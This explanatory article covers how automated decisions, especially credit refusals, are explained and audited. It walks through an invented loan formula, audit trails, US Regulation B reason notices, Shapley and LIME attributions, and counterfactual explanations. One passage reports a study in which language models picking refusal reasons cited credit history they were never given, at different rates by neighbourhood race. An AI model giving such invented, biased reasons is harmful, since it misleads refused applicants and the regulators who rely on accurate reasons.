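# Explaining and Auditing AI Decisions: Counterfactual Explanations, Audit Trails and Glass-Box Models

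## What there is to explain: data, algorithm, model and decision

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, or to produce scores and warnings that officials and employees act on. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) lists welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment among its uses. Researchers try to keep such systems accountable in two ways. Explainable AI provides methods for finding and stating the reasons behind a system's output. Algorithm auditing checks a system against a standard, such as an anti-discrimination law or the operator's own policy.

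Work on explanation began in the 1970s with "expert systems", programs made of hand-written rules that grew too complicated for users to follow. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) dates the revival of this work to 2016, when engineers needed tools to interpret neural networks and the European Union passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that covers automated decisions.

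People who ask for an explanation of "the algorithm" may mean the data, the algorithm itself, the model or the decision. An accurate explanation of one of these may not answer their question.

### The loan example

Take an invented lender that keeps records of its past loans: each borrower's income, debt and years at the current address, and whether the borrower repaid. These past records are the training data. The lender runs a program over them. The program starts from arbitrary weights for the three quantities, compares the resulting scores with the repayments on record, and shifts the weights little by little until the fit stops improving. This procedure is the learning algorithm. It returns three numbers, and with them a formula, in which income and debt are in thousands:

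score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years at address

The model is the fitted formula that turns a person's data into a score. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 40 points. An applicant with an income of 30,000, debts of 12,000 and one year at her address gets 60 − 36 + 4 = 28, so the lender refuses her. This refusal is the decision, which depends on the score, the threshold, any rules the lender applies alongside the formula, and any employee who can overrule it.

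Suppose she asks why, and the lender hands over just one of the four.

She could learn from the training data whose loans went into the model, whether they include many recent movers like her, and how often those movers failed to repay. That is useful to someone who suspects bias. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University says of the social network X that if the training data are biased, the model may stay biased whatever factors its designers consider. But she could not work out her score from the records, or how much a year at an address affects it. She would also be reading other people's financial files, which the law may forbid.

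The learning algorithm would help the applicant least. It contains instructions for finding weights, but the weights exist only after the program has run on this lender's records. On another lender's records, the same program might produce weights of 3, −2 and 1, which would give the same applicant a score of 67 and get her the loan. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) object to source-code disclosure because, for machine learning, the code shows the method of learning but not the rule learned from the data.

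In March 2023, Twitter, now X, published much of the code behind its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* that the release included code for training the ranking models, but not the models or the data. Nobody outside the company could use it to find out why a given user saw a given tweet. The code also lacked the weights that combine predicted likes, replies and retweets into a score, which Twitter stored elsewhere and published separately.

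Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, later traced the company's 2025 release, roughly 615,000 lines of code, backwards from the timeline that users see. They found 13 points where the running code depends on something missing from the release. The release names the 30 ranking weights but gives each a default of 0.0, and the values in use are in a configuration outside the code. The loan applicant's equivalent would be the formula 0 × income − 0 × debt + 0 × years at address, which would show her what the lender counts but not how much. Similarly, the auditors could establish that X's paid checkmark enters the ranking model, but not whether it raises a post's score. Engadget reported that X also left the weights out of a January 2026 release "for security reasons".

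Most applicants probably have the model in mind. With the formula, the applicant can redo the sum, see that each thousand of debt lowers her score by three points, and work out that with 4,000 less debt she would have scored exactly 40. A statement like this, which names a small change in the inputs that would have produced a different outcome, is a counterfactual explanation. She cannot see why one year at an address counts as much as 2,000 of income, because the reasons are in the training data, or whether the lender had the right figure for her debts.

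A loan refusal in Finland shows how much a decision can depend on the model. *What to explain when explaining is difficult?* (2021), by Asghari, Birner and colleagues, describes how the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned down a man with no negative credit record. The company first replied that it had no obligation to justify the decision. An investigation then found that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, lived in a city or spoken Swedish as his native language, and that his own income and credit rating had played no part. In 2018 a tribunal prohibited the practice as discrimination and threatened a fine of €100,000 if it continued.

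Asghari and colleagues conclude that a person who has been refused needs a local explanation, of the decision about them, and gets little from a global explanation of how the system works in general. The case fits that conclusion only partly. The fault lay in a scoring practice that affected many people besides this man, and an accurate local explanation, such as "your score was too low", would have hidden it.

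The decision can also depend on things outside the model. Suppose the lender recorded debts of 12,000 when the true figure was 8,000. The correct score is then 40 and the refusal is a mistake, but the error is not in the model, so studying its weights would not reveal it. Or suppose the lender refuses everyone with less than two years at an address, whatever the score. The applicant could then pay off all her debts and still be refused.

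Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, found the same gap between model and decision in a recruitment tool they assessed for a municipality before it was introduced. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. In the most limited of three possible uses, it receives applications and rejects candidates who miss a mandatory requirement, and people assess the rest. In the most extensive, it rejects candidates ranked below a cut-off without anyone looking at them. The software is the same in both, so a rejected candidate could read a complete description of it and still not know whether a person had considered her.

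### Three sources of opacity

The applicant may fail to get any of this for different reasons. Jenna Burrell distinguished three in 2016, and later writers have largely kept her division.

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. The lender withholds its weights to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the score. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property law protected it. Lack of technical skill is a separate obstacle. Even if the lender publishes everything, an applicant who cannot read code still cannot understand it.

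Some models are too complex for even an expert with full access to understand by inspecting them. The loan formula has three weights, each attached to a named quantity such as debt. A large neural network has millions of weights and passes every input through many layers of them, so no single weight stands for debt. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes Burrell, who saw a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

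The division matters because the remedies differ. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes this point from Burrell and applies it to public oversight. Publication counters secrecy but does nothing about complexity. According to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), building explanations into a system can help with lack of skill and with complexity, but secrecy is hard to remove and sometimes worth keeping. For example, few people want the tax office to publish its exact rule for choosing whom to audit.

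Burrell's three sources of opacity can occur together. X keeps its production weights secret, reading the code takes a specialist, and a language model called Grok labels posts as "spam" or "low quality" by criteria that appear nowhere in the code. Cobbe and colleagues add a fourth source, unwitting opacity, which arises when nobody thought to write down the relevant facts.

Researchers disagree about whether complexity makes some opacity unavoidable. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, holds that opacity is always somebody's choice. He argues that whoever deploys a system has judged it fit for a purpose, and that the public can demand the reasons for that judgement. He notes that aircraft software is also complex, yet has robust safety guarantees. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that some opacity may be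 irreducible. Even the designers of a neural network, who can watch every step of its training, may not understand how training produced its weights, because the result is sensitive to the starting values and the data, and each adjustment affects the next.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Kroll asks whether a system is good enough for its use, and testing can do much to settle that. The refused applicant wants to know which facts about her led to the refusal, and a certificate of the model's accuracy will not help her find out.

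A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose workings are secret or too complex to follow. A glass box is a model simple enough that a person can trace how each input changed the output. The loan formula is a black box to the applicant only while the lender keeps it secret, so publishing it is enough to make it a glass box. A neural network with millions of weights remains a black box after publication because it is too complex to follow.

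For such models, researchers have developed post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the fact without simplifying the model. The method might feed the network slightly altered copies of the application, measure how the score changes, and report that debt lowered it most. An explanation that assigns each input a share of the output is called a feature attribution. Anyone can read these shares directly from the loan formula (plus 60, minus 36, plus 4), but a post-hoc method estimates them, and the estimates may be plausible but wrong. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output.

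### Who asks, and for what

The applicant wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake, whether she can contest it and what she could change. In Europe she can also invoke a legal right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The lender, as operator, wants to know whether the model predicts repayment and where it goes wrong. An auditor asks whether thousands of decisions, taken together, comply with the law or the lender's policy. A court reviewing one contested decision needs to know which rule was in force that day, which data the lender used and who had the authority to decide.

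One disclosure rarely serves everyone, partly because people need different amounts of detail. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist. A crash investigator needs a detailed record of everything the system did, which would have been useless to the driver.

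Some effects of a model also show up only across many decisions. The published loan formula is the same for everyone, but if one ethnic group moves house more often than another, the four points it gives for each year at an address will lower that group's approval rate. No single applicant can find this in her own result, but the auditor can find it in a table of many results. The lender could hardly send that table to every applicant, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can hide what matters, whether or not anyone intends it to.

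In the municipality, Brännström and colleagues listed the questions that each role legitimately asks and judged which of them the hiring process could answer, with and without the tool. Recruiters who read and scored applications themselves could say whether a candidate met the criteria. When the tool's scores replaced their own, they could say so only in part, and in the arrangement that relied most on the tool, they could not say so at all for candidates below the cut-off. For the HR manager, however, the tool made the process more transparent. Without it, she could not reconstruct how a particular decision was made, because the shortlisting meeting kept no formal record of its reasons. When the meeting used the tool's scores, she could do so in part, presumably because software stores what it computes.

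### Explanations and audit trails

The HR manager lacked an audit trail rather than an explanation. An audit trail (some writers say transparency trail) is a time-ordered record from which someone can later reconstruct and check a decision. For the refused loan, it might record that the application arrived at 9.14 on 3 March and that the system copied income, debt and address history from a named credit file. Version 7 of the model then returned a score of 28, below the threshold of 40 in force at the time. No loan officer intervened, and the refusal went out at 9.15.

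An explanation gives the reasons for an outcome, while an audit trail records what happened, in what order and under which version. Brännström and colleagues draw a related contrast between knowing how a process is built and being able to read the values from an actual run, which they compare to "a manual in a drawer and a wall of live gauges".

A system can have an audit trail without an explanation, or the reverse. If a neural network replaced the loan formula, the trail would be just as good: an auditor could load version 7, enter the same data, get the same score and confirm that nobody had tampered with the result, but the reason for the score would remain unknown. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity for independent assessment, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. English administrative law has long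 treated human officials in a similar way. According to Cobbe and colleagues, it imposes no general duty to give reasons, and judges mostly ask whether the official followed the correct process by considering all the relevant information, ignoring anything irrelevant and not handing the decision over to someone else.

In the reverse case, a loan officer phones the applicant and truthfully tells her that her debts were too high, but writes nothing down. The lender refits the model in June. If she goes to court in the autumn, nobody can show which weights the model applied to her in March, and the only evidence for the explanation is one person's word.

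A usable audit trail has to record more than inputs and outputs. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a format with six groups of entries: the context of the decision, its logic, its links to other systems, indicators of its quality, any human override, and the times. The override entry would have mattered in the municipality, where the recruitment tool sends a minority of candidates to human evaluators instead of scoring them automatically. The output does not show which candidates these are, so two equal scores may have been produced in different ways. Engineers' debugging logs often have other gaps. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a technically complete log can prove that a system sent a message without showing who authorised it and under which policy. Storing everything does not solve the problem, because the log then exposes private data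 to people who do not need it.

Kroll and colleagues observe that even if a lender is fully open about its rule, the applicant can still wonder whether it used that rule on her. Only a record can remove that doubt. They propose designing systems so that operators can prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they announced a set of rules beforehand and applied them consistently in every case. One way to do this uses a cryptographic commitment, in which the lender publishes a digital fingerprint of its formula in advance. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the formula, but it no longer matches if anyone changes a weight. Combined with a technique called a zero-knowledge proof, the commitment would let the applicant verify that her 28 points came from that formula without seeing it. She would know that the lender had applied the same rule to her as to everyone else, but not whether the rule was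 a good one.

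## American credit refusals and the duty to give principal reasons

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit for about fifty years. This is the oldest large-scale duty to explain automated decisions. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, national origin and other grounds, and required lenders to tell refused applicants why. Regulation B, which implements the act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender must either state its reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account or declines to raise a credit limit.

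The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is in charge of Regulation B. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) sets out the purposes of the duty to give reasons, as courts and the Senate have described them. Lenders who know that they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate. Applicants learn what to improve and get a chance to correct any wrong information the lender relied on.

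### What a notice contains

Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Citing internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough, so the lender in the loan example could not simply tell the applicant that she scored 28 and needed 40.

Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the lender has to say so in the notice. The commentary advises against giving more than four reasons, since a longer list is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

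The applicant could therefore receive a lawful notice that reads "income, length of residence, debt", with no points, no threshold and none of the lender's figures about her. If the lender had the wrong figure for her debts, she would learn only that debt mattered.

The rules also cover parts of the decision made outside the model. If a loan officer turns down an applicant who passed the scoring stage, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If one fact triggers an automatic refusal, such as having lived at an address for less than two years, the lender must disclose that fact.

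### From points to reason codes

Lenders traditionally score applicants with a scorecard, a table of points for each characteristic that are added up to give a total. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how lenders build one. The lender sorts each characteristic into bands, such as ranges of "utilisation", the share of available credit that a borrower is using. Each band gets a value that reflects how common it is among past defaulters compared with borrowers who repaid. A regression then determines how heavily each characteristic counts. A given band is worth the same points for every applicant, so someone with 85% utilisation gets the same points for it whether they have a spotless fifteen-year credit history or a two-year history with recent missed payments.

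This makes reasons easy to derive. The lender compares the applicant's points on each characteristic with those of a reference group, ranks the shortfalls, and prints a standard phrase, or reason code, for each of the largest. Under the commentary on Regulation B, the reference group can be all applicants or those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those from either group.

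Suppose the average applicant in the loan example has an income of 40,000, debts of 10,000 and five years at an address, and so scores 70. Suppose the average borderline applicant has an income of 31,000, debts of 10,000 and two years at an address, and so scores 40.

| | Refused applicant's points | Average applicant's points | Shortfall | Borderline applicant's points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
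| Income | 60 | 80 | 20 | 62 | 2 |
| Debt | −36 | −30 | 6 | −30 | 6 |
| Years at address | 4 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 70 | 42 | 40 | 12 |

Compared with the average applicant, she loses points for income (−20), years at address (−16) and debt (−6), largest first. Compared with the borderline applicant, the order is reversed, so debt comes first even though it still lowers her score by six points. If the lender lists only two reasons, the notice based on the first comparison omits debt and the one based on the second omits income. The commentary expressly allows both methods, and both notices describe the same model accurately.

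The borderline comparison is probably more useful to her because it shows what separates her from applicants who were barely approved. A counterfactual would show this more directly, but Regulation B does not require one.

### Dividing up the output of a complex model

Many lenders have replaced or supplemented scorecards with machine learning. A common choice is gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors of those before it. In such a model, high utilisation can lower the score of a borrower with missed payments far more than the score of one without, so lenders can no longer look up a fixed number of points for utilisation.

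Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, worked on this problem in the model-risk department of the bank Wells Fargo. They note that finding the reasons is straightforward while a model merely adds up separate contributions, and stops being so once inputs interact, even in an otherwise simple formula. Their solution is a feature attribution based on the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Here the inputs are the team, and the gap between two scores takes the place of the winnings. The share of input j is

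φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The formula imagines turning the reference applicant into the refused one by switching one input at a time.

- n is the number of inputs, which is three in the loan example.
- S is a group of inputs other than j that have already switched, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The sign Σ means that the calculation adds up the results for every possible group, including the empty one.
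- v(S) is the model's score for a mixed applicant, who has the refused applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. When nothing has switched, v is 70, and when everything has, it is 28.
- v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) is the change in the score when j switches too.
- The fraction is a weight. An exclamation mark denotes a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6), which counts the orders in which things can happen. The weight is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before j.

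For income, the possible groups are the empty group (weight 1/3), debt alone (1/6), years alone (1/6), and debt with years (1/3). Because the loan formula is additive, switching income from 40 to 30 lowers the score by 20 points with every group, so income's share is −20. The same calculation gives −16 for years and −6 for debt, matching the table.

The method is only useful when inputs interact. Suppose the model takes off a further ten points if an applicant has both an income below 35,000 and less than two years at her address. The refused applicant now scores 18, and the gap to the average applicant is 52. The extra penalty appears only when the second of the two inputs switches. Each input switches second in half of the orders, so each takes half of the penalty. The shares become −25 for income, −21 for years and −6 for debt, which again add up to the gap.

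Splitting the penalty equally is a convention. Either a higher income or a longer stay would have removed all ten points on its own. The applicant could reasonably say that the low income and the short stay were each responsible for the whole penalty, but the shares would then add up to more than the gap.

Lenders also have to choose what replaces the inputs that have not switched. Nair and colleagues use a fixed reference record, an approach called Baseline Shapley, which requires only repeated runs of the model. Other versions average over many records. Baseline Shapley, like any version that fills in the remaining inputs without regard to those already switched, can produce combinations that no real applicant could have. Utilisation, for example, is a borrower's balance divided by her credit limit, so switching it alone leaves it inconsistent with the other two. Sudjianto and Burakov deal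 with this by switching all three together.

Another widely used method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), generates many slightly altered copies of an applicant's application, runs the model on each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The weights of that formula are the explanation. For the loan formula, LIME would recover the weights 2, −3 and 4 for every applicant. LIME's weights measure how steeply the score responds to each input near the applicant's own values, whereas a Shapley value measures how much of a particular gap each input accounts for, so the two methods can rank inputs differently without either being wrong.

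Neither predicts what would happen to the applicant's finances if she changed something. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that people often mistake these for causal effects. The −20 attributed to income does not mean a pay rise would make her a safer borrower.

### What the CFPB told lenders, and what it withdrew

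In the 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, and that the law does not permit them to use an algorithm that prevents this. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

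The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with how specific the reasons must be. Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, and the CFPB told lenders that ticking the nearest item was not enough if it was inaccurate. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be an inadequate reason. If it cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, the lender would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, not just "purchasing history". In January 2025, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the CFPB examined lenders that used scoring models and called on them to test and validate their reasons rigorously.

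On 12 May 2025, under a new acting director, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The agency gave general reasons. It wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back enforcement. It identified no error in either circular and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". In July 2026 the CFPB's web page for the 2023 circular was marked "Content has been archived", and there is no sign that the agency has reinstated either document.

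The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the act and Regulation B. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) still describes the notices as a legal requirement in November 2026. The circulars had created no new obligations, and much of their content came from the official commentary, which was not on the list. But lenders lost a clear warning. The commentary requires accurate reasons but doesn't mention machine learning, so a lender with a black-box model must now work out how the accuracy requirement applies to a post-hoc explanation, and has less reason to fear that the CFPB will check.

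### How far attributions disagree

The loan example reversed the order of reasons using invented numbers, but Sudjianto and Burakov produced a similar reversal in simulated credit-bureau records. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, her leading reason was the delinquency. They then kept her file and the model the same but compared her with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers and who used 27% of their credit on average, and her leading reason became her use of credit.

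The main factor identified for a decision can also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models of different types that make the same prediction. In its criminal justice example, two models rate a defendant as high-risk. The main factor is prior convictions for the gradient-boosted model, with 38% of the attribution, and age for the logistic regression, with 42%. The study controlled for random variation in training and attributes the difference to the type of model.

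When two models reach the same decision in different ways, accurate explanations of them should differ, so differing explanations are not necessarily a fault in the attribution method. But an applicant who reads "length of residence" on a credit notice may naturally take it as a fact about herself, when an equally accurate model might have refused her for another reason.

Attribution methods can also disagree about a single model, in which case at least some of them may be misleading. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested such methods on tabular data, some of it synthetic, and found that none was best under all conditions. It warns against choosing a method by reputation, because a plausible but inaccurate explanation does particular harm when someone uses it to contest a refusal. According to *Feature salience* (2026), attributions follow how conspicuous a feature is, whether or not it is informative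 for the task. This casts doubt on whether attributions reveal what a model has learned. Many had concluded that they do after one method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark did help to tell horses from cars. The paper's evidence concerns images, and may not carry over to a credit file with a few dozen numbers.

Testing which explanation is the most faithful may not settle such disagreements, because the tests conflict too. One common test keeps only the inputs the explanation names and checks whether the model still gives the same output. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either a recent default or heavy debts, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only her debts does well on the first test, because the debts alone are enough for a refusal. It does badly on the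 second, because without the debts the model would still refuse her for the default. A third test measures how well an attribution predicts changes in the score. Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of the three tests can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two.

They think the general requirement of faithfulness leaves choices open, but they do not conclude that it is meaningless. The purpose of the explanation can settle some of those choices. For credit notices, they examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons by their average Baseline Shapley contribution. They found that the form and purpose of the notice justified some of the procedure's choices and left others unresolved. A lender can exploit the choices left open, because post-hoc explanations can be made misleading.

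Some systems skip attribution and let a language model choose the reason codes. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave language models real mortgage applications in two versions, one placed in a mostly White neighbourhood and the other in a minority one. Although the prompt contained no credit information, a model adapted for finance cited credit history as a reason for refusal in 52.6% of cases for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for White ones. A lender that gave this reason in a notice would be naming a factor it had not considered, which the commentary on Regulation B forbids.

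### Whether an attribution can show that a refusal was wrong

Even a faithful attribution may not help an applicant who believes that the lender made a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the usual explanations do not give her enough to overturn the decision. The paper counts a decision as wrong if it is wrong by the lender's own standards. If the lender wants to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, a refusal is an error when the applicant's true data support a chance above 50%. It is an error in a stronger sense if she would in fact have repaid.

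They dispute the idea that an explanation combined with common sense can expose mistakes. They trained a decision tree on a well-known set of German credit records, and it refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. LIME likewise gave the size of the loan a positive weight. Asking for more money should not improve one's chances, so the model is evidently wrong. But the explanation doesn't show whether the mistake is the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382.

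The general result is similar. If the common-sense rule is correct and LIME's straight line fits closely enough, a weight with the wrong sign proves that the model's estimate is off for somebody near the applicant, but not that any decision is wrong. In one counterexample, a single characteristic, running from 0 to 1, equals a person's true chance of repaying. For an applicant at 0.6, the model estimates 0.8, and its estimate falls as the characteristic rises, which is the wrong direction. LIME reproduces this slope exactly. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, the model correctly approves her and decides correctly for everyone close to her.

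The credit example is weak evidence about real lenders. The researchers let the decision tree grow without limit, and it classified only 68% of test cases correctly. Approving every applicant would have been correct about 70% of the time, so a competent lender would not use the tree. The logical point still holds for any model that is sometimes wrong.

The theorem about LIME does not cover Shapley values, which Freiesleben and colleagues mention only in passing, but a simpler argument supports the same conclusion. Shapley values always add up to the difference between two scores from one model, and their formula does not include repayment. The applicant's values of −20, −16 and −6 would therefore be the same whether she was a good risk or a bad one.

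Their claim is narrower than it may sound. They also apply it to rules of the form "anyone with these characteristics should get the loan", but if such a rule is correct and covers the applicant, her refusal is wrong. In their counterexample, the applicant falls outside the rule. Their conclusion can still stand, because when the rule does cover her, the rule and her file are enough to prove the error without the explanation.

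Second, they set aside decisions made on unlawful grounds, which they acknowledge as a separate basis for a challenge. An attribution can matter a great deal in such a challenge. The Finnish applicant whom Svea Ekonomi refused did not have to show that he would have repaid, because it was enough that his sex, native language and place of residence had counted against him. A faithful attribution could have revealed that. The American notices, too, were originally intended in part to discourage discrimination.

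Freiesleben and colleagues recommend other kinds of evidence for overturning a refusal as a mistake. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose that the lender could have trained 100 models with equally defensible settings, of which 30 would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her. They prove that a model drawn at random from such a set has at least a 30% chance of deciding her case wrongly. That figure applies to the random draw and not to her particular refusal, because if she is a bad risk, the 30 approvals are the errors. Still, the disagreement shows that the outcome depended partly on arbitrary choices, which is a fair reason for the lender to look again. Another kind of evidence is information that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The lender then has to judge how much it changes her chance of repaying.

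The most practical kind is proof that the lender's data were wrong. If the applicant can show that she owes only 8,000, a lender that trusts its own model has to approve her. An attribution cannot supply that proof, but she can use it to find which figure to check, so it is more useful in a dispute than the theorems alone imply. A notice with two reasons would mention debt only if the lender had used borderline applicants as the baseline. She would also need to see the figure that the lender used, which Regulation B does not require the notice to include. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct it, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

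## The 2017 proposal to explain decisions by counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that companies tell people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have got it with £45,000. An American credit notice lists the factors that counted against an applicant, but it need not include what would have got her the loan.

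The 2017 proposal took its idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed "what if" statements by asking what happens in the possible world closest to ours. A counterfactual explanation describes the closest world in which the decision is different.

In 2017, the GDPR had passed but not yet taken effect, and lawyers disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues thought it did not, because the word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital. They still wanted companies to provide counterfactuals to anyone who asked, for favourable as well as unfavourable decisions, and whether or not an employee had taken part in the decision. The EU's highest court has since ruled on what the law requires, in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

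### Three aims without the model

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell think an explanation should help a person understand why she got a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better one in future. They argue that a company can meet all three aims without disclosing its model.

One part of the argument is that disclosing how the model works would achieve little, because leading neural networks at the time had more than ten million parameters and people can hold only about seven items in working memory. Disclosure can also reveal trade secrets, expose other people's personal data and help applicants game the system. The other part is that the applicant's aims concern facts about herself, and the lender can tell her which of those facts made the difference without describing how the model combines them.

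This argument is most convincing when the lender's data are wrong. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but a company may hold tens of thousands of items about someone and, under the 2017 paper's interpretation, need not disclose which ones affected the decision. If the loan applicant really owes 8,000, learning that she would have got the loan with that level of debt shows her that the lender's figure is wrong and that the error led to the refusal.

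A counterfactual contributes less to understanding, because the applicant learns that the decision depended on her debts but not why the lender counts them as it does, or what else it counted. Wachter and colleagues call counterfactuals a minimal form of explanation and say that other methods are necessary where people need to know how a system works. A counterfactual's advice on how to get a different decision in future holds only while the model stays the same. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could freeze the model for that applicant, or promise to honour the counterfactual if she meets its terms within a set period. Later researchers tested whether acting on such advice works.

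### Searching for the smallest change

To compute a counterfactual, the lender looks for the altered applicant x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the applicant's actual data, and x′ is the altered version.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered version.
- y′ is the target output, which is 40 points in the loan example. The squared difference between f(x′) and y′ penalises any gap between the two.
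- d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual and the altered data.
- λ sets how heavily the gap counts compared with the distance.

The search works like training, except that it holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the data. It starts from a random x′ and repeatedly makes the small change that would reduce the total most. If the output is still too far from the target, the program raises λ and searches again. With a complex model, the search can get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the program starts from several random points and keeps the best result.

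Suppose the search may change only the loan applicant's income, and each extra thousand adds 1/8 to the distance. With λ at 0.001, the gap has so little weight that the search changes nothing. At 0.01, it adds about 4,440 to her income, for a score of 36.9. At 0.1 it adds 5,840, for a score of 39.7, and at 1 it adds 5,980, for 39.97. The score approaches 40 without reaching it, so someone has to decide when it is close enough. An applicant who raised her income by exactly 5,840 would still be below the threshold.

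A very large λ, however, makes search methods unstable, because the total then forms a deep, narrow valley along the model's decision boundary (Russell, 2019, *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*). For models that add up weighted inputs, as the loan formula does, Russell instead made the target a strict condition and used integer programming to find the smallest change that meets it.

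Only the applicant can treat the model as a black box. The lender needs its inner workings to compute the gradient, which the search requires and which measures how the model's output responds to a tiny change in each input. The function f must also include any rule outside the score, such as a minimum of two years at an address. Otherwise, the counterfactual could give an income at which the lender would still refuse the applicant.

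### How the distance selects the reason

The applicant is 12 points short. She could make them up with 6,000 more income, 4,000 less debt or three more years at her address. All three counterfactuals are correct, and the distance function determines which one she receives.

The simplest distance adds up the raw changes. The totals are 6, 4 and 3, and the lender would tell her about her years at the address because that total is the smallest. But the result depends on the units. If the lender recorded address history in months, the 3 would become 36, and the lender would tell her about her debt instead.

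Wachter and colleagues avoid this by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) in the training data. To find the MAD of income, the lender takes the median income, works out how far each borrower's income is from it, and takes the median of those differences. The MAD shows how much a feature typically varies, and a few very rich borrowers hardly affect it. The distance is then

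d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where Σ adds up the results for every feature k. Suppose the MADs are 8 for income, 5 for debt and 3 for years.

| Change | Raw distance | MAD | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +6 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Debt −4 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Years +3 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

The income counterfactual is now the closer one, by a narrow margin. If the incomes of the lender's past borrowers were slightly more similar, with a MAD of 7, the figure for income would rise to 0.86 and the debt counterfactual would be closer, even with the same scoring formula. If the lender has overstated her debts, only a counterfactual about debt gives her a reason to check them.

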